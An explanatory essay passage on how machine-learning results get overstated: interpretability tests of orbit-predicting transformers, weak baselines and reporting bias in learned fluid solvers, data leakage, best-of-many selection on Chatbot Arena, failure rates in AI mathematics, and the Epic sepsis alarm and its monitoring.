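Large language models are trained on text about Newton's law, so Vafa and colleagues gave a smaller version of the force test to three leading models of mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the other values. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun but not that the values were forces.

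A model that recognised them would need only one known force. The masses stay the same throughout an orbit, so if the force is F₀ at distance r₀, it is F₀ × (r₀/r)² at distance r. In the example prompt, the force is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ at a distance of 26.99, so it should be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ at the last position, where the distance is 25.62.

Most of the predictions were poor. The formulas recovered from them were simpler than those in the table, but they also indicated that the models had not applied the law. The test used only five systems and one style of prompt, so it can't show whether the models failed to recognise the force or failed to calculate it, and it provides little evidence about newer models.

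### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the evidence

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network. They looked for a single weighted sum of the numbers computed by one layer that would give the force for every input. They compared this readout with other methods on 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training.

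| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Weighted sum of the unchanged network's internal numbers | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

They blame narrow fine-tuning data. Every example they used had a star of the same mass, and fine-tuning weakened the network's internal record of speed and distance. This could explain the poor force predictions for our solar system, which has only one star. But in Vafa and colleagues' larger test, the stars ranged from half to five times the Sun's mass, and the recovered formulas were still wrong.

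Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues trained networks on simulated supernovae, and none of them predicted the explosions well. When they estimated the energy from a network's internal activity without changing the network, the error averaged 140%. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the error to 18%. But the fine-tuned network had learned about energy from the new examples, so the lower error is little evidence of what it learned in its original training.

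The objection is a good one, but the readout shows only that someone can calculate the force from the network's internal numbers. The network may not use the force to predict positions. An average error of 24.5% is also far from an exact law, and the formula that Internò and colleagues recovered from the readout contained 1/r² plus a term that shouldn't be there.

### A training set-up that recovers the force

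In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the training instead of the test. They trace part of the original failure to the 7,000 bins. The network starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from the data which bins are next to each other. In Vafa and colleagues' network, the best weighted sum of each bin's numbers after training accounted for only 86% of the variation in the true coordinate.

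Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates directly and added noise to the training inputs, which kept small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. When a network could use 100, its internal numbers accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions and about 90% of the variation in the force. With only two, they accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the force but less of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions.

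A standard approximation helps to explain the difference. If a planet is at position p₀ and then at p₁ after a short time Δt, its next position is roughly

p₂ ≈ 2p₁ − p₀ + a(Δt)².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. The last term depends on the acceleration a, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only two positions can predict the next one by computing the force, whereas a network given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and follow it.

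So a transformer can learn to represent the force, but Liu and colleagues had made the problem easier by giving every planet's star the same mass. If the masses had differed, two positions would have been enough to calculate a planet's velocity, but not how strongly its star was pulling it.

The networks that used more past positions also predicted orbits more accurately. An engineer who chose the network with the lowest prediction error would have picked one that fitted ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would work better in truly unfamiliar situations.

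Liu and colleagues' results also make Internò and colleagues' readout harder to interpret. Its correlation of 0.91 with the force means it accounted for about 83% of the force's variation, no more than Liu and colleagues found in networks that fitted ellipses. The comparison is rough, because Internò and colleagues used less familiar orbits. But a network can contain a fair approximation of the force and still predict an orbit by continuing a curve.

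### A small network whose method is known

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer network adds numbers modulo 113. Adding modulo 113 means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They used mechanistic interpretability, which is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by finding the calculations inside it.

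A clock does the same with 12, since five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock. To get this answer with the network's method, turn each number into an angle, at 30° per hour. Then 9 becomes A = 270° and 5 becomes B = 150°. Two trigonometric identities combine them:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

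These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The extra full turn makes no difference, because 420° and 60° are the same point on the circle. Each possible answer has an angle C and gets the score cos(A + B − C). The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are 3.2° apart, and the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by using several circles, each with a different step between consecutive numbers. On a circle where the step is 40 times as large, the same wrong answers are 127° from the right one and score −0.61. When the network adds up the scores from all the circles, the right answer is well ahead. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight such step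 sizes, or frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by removing parts of the calculation, a method called ablation. They separated the network's activity into waves of different frequencies and deleted some of them. If the explanation is right, deleting the frequencies it involves should ruin the answers, while deleting the others should do little harm. These tests and an analysis of the weights confirmed the explanation.

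The explanation also accounts for grokking, an odd feature of the training. The network first memorised its examples and did badly on other pairs, then much later became accurate on those too. Nanda and colleagues found that the trigonometric method grew gradually before the test results improved, and that the network afterwards lost the parts it had used for memorising.

This is a stronger explanation than a statistical bound on average error, because it shows why each answer is right. But it covers only 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network cannot take the number 114 as input. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* also notes that different training settings can produce different mechanisms, so an explanation of one network may not apply to another.

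### Predicting failures from the inside

If researchers knew a model's method, they could work out where it would fail before anyone used it there. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did something close to this with hundreds of small transformers. They chose artificial tasks in which several rules fit the training distribution perfectly but give different answers elsewhere. They recorded each network's attention patterns, which show the parts of the input it draws on, using only familiar inputs. These patterns let them predict which rule the network would follow on unfamiliar inputs.

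The prediction didn't depend on a correct account of the mechanism. When Li and colleagues disabled the parts that produced a pattern, they found that some of those parts had been suppressing the rule the pattern predicted. The patterns were useful as a warning sign, but they didn't always cause the behaviour.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models on five tasks. In one, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. The researchers identify the internal features that produce correct answers on familiar inputs. For a new input, they check whether the model uses the same mechanism, and if it does, they predict that the answer will be correct.

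This can flag a doubtful answer even when nobody knows the right one, but only for a task whose mechanism researchers have already found. In both studies, the researchers also chose the types of new input on which they tested their predictions. Neither study revealed an unsuspected failure in a model as large as those now in wide use. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures of generalisation as a significant challenge for interpretability.

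## Machine learning for fluid equations: successes published, failures not

Most people who use a model cannot examine its internal calculations or test it in new conditions, so they rely on published results. These give too favourable a picture if researchers publish successes more often than failures, a distortion known as reporting bias. Research on fluid flow is a useful case because two physicists have reviewed much of it and rerun some of the comparisons.

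The equations of fluid flow relate how velocity and pressure change over time to how they vary from place to place. Engineers can rarely solve them exactly, so they use a program called a numerical solver, which works in small time steps on a grid of cells, as a conventional weather forecast does. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. In two dimensions, halving the width of the cells quadruples their number and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work increases about eightfold.

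A learned model can replace all or part of the solver. Researchers typically run the solver many times and train a neural network to reproduce its results. If the network is much faster, an engineer could use it to test thousands of designs. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) argue that such a model's only likely advantage is speed. The model may be inaccurate for conditions unlike those in its training data, and its errors may grow until the simulation breaks down.

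### Seventy-six claims of success

McGreivy and Hakim looked for every article that uses machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compares its speed with a standard solver's. They went through the publications of 258 researchers and the articles citing two key papers, up to April 2023. They found 358 candidates, and 82 met their criteria. The learned model beat the standard solver in 76 of the 82 articles (93%), lost in four, and had similar or mixed results in two.

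They then checked whether each of the 76 successes had used a fair baseline, the existing method against which a new model is compared. Their first rule was that the two methods must be compared at either equal accuracy or equal running time. Otherwise, a solver could seem about eight times faster just because it ran on a grid with cells twice as wide. Their second rule was that the baseline must be an efficient method for the equation being solved.

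Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule. Of these, 25 used an inefficient method as the baseline, and the other 35 broke a rule only by comparing the methods at unequal accuracy. Fourteen articles used a strong baseline, and two were doubtful. The articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements.

These verdicts involve judgement, so McGreivy and Hakim emailed the researchers behind each article. They received 15 replies about 23 articles. The researchers agreed with the verdicts in seven replies, disagreed in six and gave further information in two. McGreivy and Hakim changed six entries as a result. Even if ten of the remaining verdicts against articles were wrong, about two thirds of the claims would still rest on weak baselines.

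### From 440 times as fast to 7 times

The most cited article in the review introduced the Fourier neural operator, a network that predicts two-dimensional flow. The article reported that on a 256 by 256 grid the network took 0.005 seconds and the standard solver took 2.2 seconds, making the network 440 times as fast. The article's summary claimed a speed-up of up to a thousand times.

But the solver's answer was much more accurate than the network's. The researchers had also reduced the solver's results to a 64 by 64 grid for use as data. Running the solver on that coarser grid from the start would make the cells four times as wide and cut the work by a factor of about 64. The solver would then take roughly 0.034 seconds, and the network would be only 7 times as fast.

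That is a rough estimate, but McGreivy and Hakim got the same figure when they ran a different standard method at equal accuracy. Their method stores eight numbers per cell to describe how the flow varies inside it, and it needed only a 7 by 7 grid, so it tracked 392 numbers instead of 65,536. They ran it on a laptop's ordinary processor, while the network ran on a graphics processor, so the ratio could change if both used the same hardware.

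The network also has to save at least as much time as it took to generate its data and train it. Suppose that took ten hours, or 36,000 seconds. The network would have to make about 16,400 predictions to recover that time if each saved 2.195 seconds, and 1.2 million if each saved only 0.03 seconds.

McGreivy and Hakim used stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons from ten articles, and the standard method beat the learned one in seven of those articles. The table shows five of the ten.

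| Equation and learned method | Reported speed | Speed against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow, Fourier neural operator | Up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow, learned solver on a coarse grid | 40–80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| A quantity carried along by a flow, DeepONet | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation (a simplified fluid in one dimension), another DeepONet | Up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
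| Poisson's equation (used to find the pressure), learned solver | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

The second row shows why a fair comparison requires more than equal accuracy. The original comparison was at equal accuracy, but another standard method was more than 80 times as fast as the one it used. The same researchers later tested a similar learned solver against the faster method, which outperformed it.

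McGreivy and Hakim attribute such choices partly to a lack of expertise. Even specialists find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest for a given equation, and machine-learning researchers often aren't specialists in solvers.

### The missing failures

Weak baselines can make failures look like successes, and some failures may never be published. Suppose 100 groups test learned solvers and 30 beat the standard method. If all 30 publish but only 7 of the other 70 do, then 30 of the 37 published articles, or 81%, will report a success.

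McGreivy and Hakim give several pieces of evidence that researchers report successes more often than failures. Among the articles citing one well-known paper on learned solvers, they found 232 whose abstracts described results as good or bad. Of these, 220 mentioned only good results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones. Some articles in the main review gave running times for some equations but not others. Three compared against a strong baseline in the body but a weaker one in the abstract.

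McGreivy and Hakim also compared the 76 successes with 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks. Such a network learns to satisfy the equation directly, which usually takes hours or days, while a standard solver needs seconds or minutes. The speed comparison appeared in the abstract for 80% of the successes and 8% of the articles on physics-informed networks. They conclude that researchers almost always highlight good results but rarely report bad ones.

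This comparison between the two groups is weaker than it looks. The main review accepted only articles that compared speeds, so every article in the first group was certain to mention a speed comparison somewhere. Only seven articles in the second group mentioned one at all, and five of those did so in the abstract. The other 53 may have left it out because, as McGreivy and Hakim say, everyone in the field knows that these networks are slow, but a reader from outside the field would not learn this from those articles.

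McGreivy and Hakim say that they have evidence of reporting bias, not proof. Their review stops in 2023, so it doesn't show how good current solvers are. It also leaves out weather models, whose comparison with physics models raised different questions of fairness. McGreivy had worked on learned solvers himself, and in his doctoral thesis, *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024), he concluded that using machine learning for such equations is "not as promising as we initially believed".

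### Leakage

A study can use a strong baseline and still exaggerate a model's accuracy if information about the test cases gets into training. This is called leakage, and contamination of language-model benchmarks is one form of it. Suppose 300 of a test's 1,000 cases are also in the training data, and the model has memorised them. If it gets 20% of the other 700 wrong, it makes 140 errors, so its measured error rate is 14%, but its error rate on new cases would be 20%.

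*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions leakage in a well-known paper, a 2020 cancer study in *Nature* that had over 600 citations before anyone found the problem.

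The list shows that leakage is widespread, but it doesn't give a rate. It contains only studies that found errors, so dividing 648 by the number of papers they examined would overstate the problem in science as a whole. It also leaves out any leakage that nobody has looked for.

### The best of 27

Another way to get an inflated score is to test many models and publish only the best result. Suppose a company tests 27 variants of a model that are all equally good. Each variant's score differs from its true quality by a random error, which we can take to be normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A single score has a 97.7% chance of being less than 2σ above the true value. The chance that all 27 are is

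0.97725²⁷ ≈ 0.54,

so there is a 46% chance that the best score is at least 2σ too high. On average, the best of 27 is 2.0σ too high, compared with 0.85σ for the best of 3 and 2.2σ for the best of 50. A researcher who trains 27 networks with different settings and reports the best test score gets the same kind of boost.

The number 27 comes from a dispute about Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the month before it released Llama 4. Companies did not have to publish every variant's score, and the version on the public leaderboard was not necessarily the one customers could use.

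*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, gives two ratings for a model that was submitted twice, 1069 ± 27 and 1054 ± about 20. If ±27 is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 14 points, and the highest-rated of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 28 points too high. On the usual rating scale, a 28-point lead means winning about 54% of votes against the other model.

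More votes make σ smaller. LMArena estimates that choosing the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes. It says the boost of over 100 points in Singh and colleagues' paper came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. The boost from selection also fades once the chosen model is public, because new votes don't depend on the earlier selection. After another 3,000 votes, an 11-point boost would fall to about 5.5 points.

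LMArena adds that private testing helps companies find their best model, which is good for users, and that any company may do it under a policy published in March 2024. Variants differ in quality, so part of the best one's lead is usually real. But a reader who sees only one score can't tell how large that part is or that 26 other variants were tested.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. LMArena promised a milder remedy: if a company has tested more than ten variants in parallel, it will label the published score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. Neither side is neutral, since several of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

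They also disagree about whether companies can train models to suit Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, and the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that this test has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so it provides little evidence about human votes. The experiment does show that a model can improve a lot on one kind of question by training on similar ones, though this needn't make it better at anything else.

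### Counting the failures in mathematics

A correct mathematical proof stays correct however many failed attempts came before it, whereas a leaderboard score chosen from many may be too high. But to estimate how likely a model is to solve the next problem, we need to know how many problems it tried as well as how many it solved.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test designed to supply one. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and 652 of those listed on Thomas Bloom's website were unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 that he considered important and difficult. Five models each got one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them.

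GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more. All 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed.

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, so someone who saw only the five solutions would think Astra could settle an important open problem for less than $1,400.

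The 3% also depends on the test conditions. Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. For an earlier Erdős problem, OpenAI's model produced an 18-page proof, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a release by OpenAI. A model that fails with a $300 budget may succeed with a larger one, and a newer model may succeed where it failed.

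OpenAI's announcements have gradually included more of this information. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI had not reported how many problems it had tried without success. In September, OpenAI said that a model had solved more than 100 open problems, but didn't say which ones.

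The October release of 722 manuscripts did include a denominator. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Counting one success per family gives a success rate of about 9%, rather than the 18% obtained by counting every manuscript.

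Even that rate is a rough guide. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems too, but some of the proofs that no computer has checked may be wrong. The rate also depends on how hard the 4,000 problems were, so it can't be compared directly with Astra's 3% on Bloom's selection.

OpenAI says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each of the 4,000 attempts took that long, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per family of results. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem, although its advisory group had recommended disclosing prompts and computing costs. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew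 Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that people should treat this as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

Testing models on a fixed set of problems also reveals their wrong answers. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published First Proof, ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the group found that publicly available models wrote confident proofs for all ten, but only two of the proofs were correct. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model and thought at least six of its proofs were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six.

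### Publishing failures

One proposed remedy for reporting bias is the registered report, in which researchers submit their question and method to a journal before they do the experiment. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the result. McGreivy and Hakim recommend registered reports for machine learning.

The best evidence that registered reports work comes from psychology. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a study by Scheel and colleagues in which 96% of 152 ordinary articles reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. The format may not explain all of the difference, because researchers choose whether to write a registered report and may prefer it for ideas they are less sure about.

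Machine-learning researchers have so far shown little interest in registering their study plans in advance. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) note in *Reproducibility* that NeurIPS, a leading conference, held workshops for preregistered studies in 2020 and 2021, but that such initiatives attracted few submissions. Preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, although researchers who have tried it generally recommend it.

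Another remedy is to provide places to publish negative results. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, list several, including a journal for interesting negative results that had seen little activity in recent years and a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" that was still running in 2023. They also suggest that conferences review papers in two stages, with the results hidden in the first. None of this shows that such venues reduce reporting bias in machine learning. Their effect may also be limited because many failures never reach a journal. Lee cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which researchers had not written up about two thirds of the null results.

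McGreivy and Hakim also suggest that funding agencies set challenge problems that standard methods can't solve, or can solve only with great effort, and whose answers can be checked. Researchers working on these problems couldn't choose a weak baseline. But the problems wouldn't help an engineer who wants to know whether a learned solver is faster than the one she already has.

A common objection to publishing failures is that a good idea may fail only because the researcher chose poor training settings or made a programming mistake. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results have the same weakness, since a small improvement may come from a lucky setting or a convenient choice of data.

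The reply is only partly right. One well-checked success is enough to prove that a method can work, but a failure shows only that it didn't work as tried. We learn more from a failure when the researchers report which settings they tried and how much computing they used, as Epoch AI did with its limit of $300 per problem. Lee proposes labelling failures by whether the method was flawed, the idea was wrong or nobody can tell.

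The objection also applies to the successes in McGreivy and Hakim's review. In most of the 76 articles, the learned solver outperformed the standard solver because the researchers had run the standard solver on an unnecessarily fine grid or had chosen an inefficient standard method.

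## A hospital sepsis alarm that missed most cases

McGreivy and Hakim could expose weak baselines because the studies were published and the solvers were easy to rerun. A model in daily use goes unchecked unless someone collects the right answers and compares them with its outputs. The first large independent test of one widely used hospital alarm appeared about three years after the alarm's release.

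Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. It causes a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague, so hospitals want software that warns them. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of about half of US patients, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It calculates a risk score from a weighted sum of items in the patient's record and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff get an alert if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, Epic developed the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds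 of hospitals adopted it.

### The test at Michigan

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases.

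The summaries by the US research institute NHLBI and by Dai and Pratte (2021), in *External validation shows Epic Sepsis Model is a poor predictor of sepsis*, give the underlying counts: 2,552 stays with sepsis, 1,709 of them missed, and 6,971 stays with an alert. Per 1,000 admissions, that makes:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
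| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Picking 181 patients at random would have found about 12 of the 66 cases, so the model was only a little better than chance. Overall accuracy would be misleading here, because the model was right about 797 patients in 1,000, while an alarm that never went off would have been right about 934.

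Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the alarm missed still received antibiotics in time, because clinicians had recognised the illness themselves. The alarm's contribution was to flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, which is about 5 per 1,000 admissions, or one for every 38 alerts.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that a higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also said that the staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients, and told TechTarget that the model can identify sepsis up to four hours before clinicians do.

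The point about the threshold is true, but a higher threshold wouldn't have made the model good. It would have reduced the 159 false alarms, but it could only have added to the 44 missed cases. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.63.

The two sides also defined sepsis differently. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset by when clinicians intervened. Wong, Otles and colleagues used criteria from US public health agencies. Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from this difference in definitions. But a model that learns to predict when clinicians will intervene may not help them much.

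### An echo of the doctors' suspicion

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined this problem using the scores of 77,000 adults at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they included scores from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.53, hardly better than guessing, when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection.

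The original model used antibiotic orders as an input. These orders are a shortcut, like the hospital markers in the X-rays. A doctor who orders antibiotics or a blood culture usually suspects an infection already, so such orders predict sepsis well, but an alert that depends on them comes too late to be useful.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, signs of treatment appeared before the patient met the criteria, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* (2024). Many patients' records may have contained little data that early, which could also have lowered the AUC. Under either explanation, the score had almost no value when a warning would have helped most.

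Other hospitals had mixed results. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston in 2023. There the model raised an alert at some point in 41% of the sepsis cases, but caught only 14.7% within a six-hour window. HealthITAnalytics describes a 2023 study in which the model outperformed three simple scoring rules that hospitals also use, although its alerts came too late to use effectively.

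### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, no longer has the same problem with antibiotic orders, and can be adjusted to each hospital's past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To compare the health systems, the study set the threshold in each one so that the model caught 60% of the cases in the analysis.

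| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Share of alerted patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version was better everywhere than the old one, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The new version's scores also seem to do more than reflect what doctors already suspect, since its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

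The last column shows a weakness that doesn't appear in the AUC. The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before they had a blood count. If we count them as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%. The thresholds also differ so much that one hospital could not safely use another's.

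False alarms remain common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUC of 0.86 when it judged each hospital stay as a whole, but 0.62 when it judged each score separately. A stay counts as a success if at least one of perhaps a hundred scores crosses the threshold before sepsis begins, even if the others were useless. When each score was judged separately, the model gave about 24 false alerts for every true one.

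In August 2025, Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and that more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Why nobody noticed sooner

False alarms annoy the staff, but a missed case produces no alert for anyone to question. Clinicians treat the patient, and the record doesn't show that the alarm should have gone off. To find the misses, someone has to list all the sepsis patients afterwards and look up their earlier scores.

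The outcome is also known only after the score, sometimes days later, and treatment can change it. Suppose the alarm rings for 100 patients, of whom 30 would develop sepsis without treatment. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the cases, the record will show 10 correct alerts and 90 false ones, making a helpful alarm look inaccurate.

Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. A common definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, counts a patient as a case only if someone has ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help create the case that makes it look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. But they found no change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small.

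The definition of sepsis is itself a problem. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases. They would have started antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alarm could go off before a patient meets the definition and still be later than when clinicians would have started treatment.

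Finally, each hospital sees only its own patients. A hospital where the alarm rings for 18% of admissions cannot tell from this alone whether that is unusual, or whether the alarm works better elsewhere. Many hospitals also adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

### Monitoring without outcomes

Because outcomes take time and money to collect, engineers often monitor a model's inputs and outputs instead. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) did a simple version of this by counting the Epic model's alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Counting alerts requires no diagnoses, but an increase could mean either that patients were sicker or that the model was getting worse.

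Statistical tests can compare new inputs with old ones more carefully, but they also react to harmless changes, because with enough patients almost any real difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose the average patient is 0.2 years older this year than last, and ages have a standard deviation of 18 years. With 100,000 patients in each year, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so the test raises an alarm even though the change would hardly affect the model's accuracy.

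Disagreement between models is a better signal. Models can do equally well on familiar data and still behave differently elsewhere, as the fifty image networks did. If two models give opposite yes-or-no answers for a new patient, one must be wrong. If they keep agreeing, the change in the inputs is more likely to be harmless.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turned this idea into a method called D3M. It judges whole batches of cases, unlike a warning attached to a single output, and works in three steps:

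1. **Train.** The network's last layer learns a range of plausible scores for each patient instead of one fixed score. The average over this range gives the prediction that the hospital uses. Random draws from the range stand in for other models that fit the training data about as well.
2. **Calibrate.** The method takes a batch of, say, 100 patients kept back from the old data and draws many alternative sets of predictions. For each set, it calculates the share of patients for whom the alternative differs from the hospital's prediction, and it records the largest share. Repeating this with many batches shows how large the maximum disagreement usually gets when nothing has changed.
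3. **Monitor.** The method does the same with 100 new patients, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. It raises an alarm if the maximum disagreement is higher than in 95% of the old batches.

For example, if the maximum was below 12% in 95 of every 100 old batches and is 18% in the new one, the alarm goes off. When nothing has changed, about 5% of batches should cause a false alarm. The third step doesn't use the training data, so the hospital doesn't need to keep old patient records on the monitoring system.

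Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on records from general internal medicine, using a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and monitored it in half-year periods after that. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M correctly raised few alarms, while the methods it was compared with raised more. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and monitored it while adding growing numbers of patients from other age groups. Performance fell clearly, and all the methods detected the drop, so D3M's advantage on the hospital data was its lower rate of false alarms.

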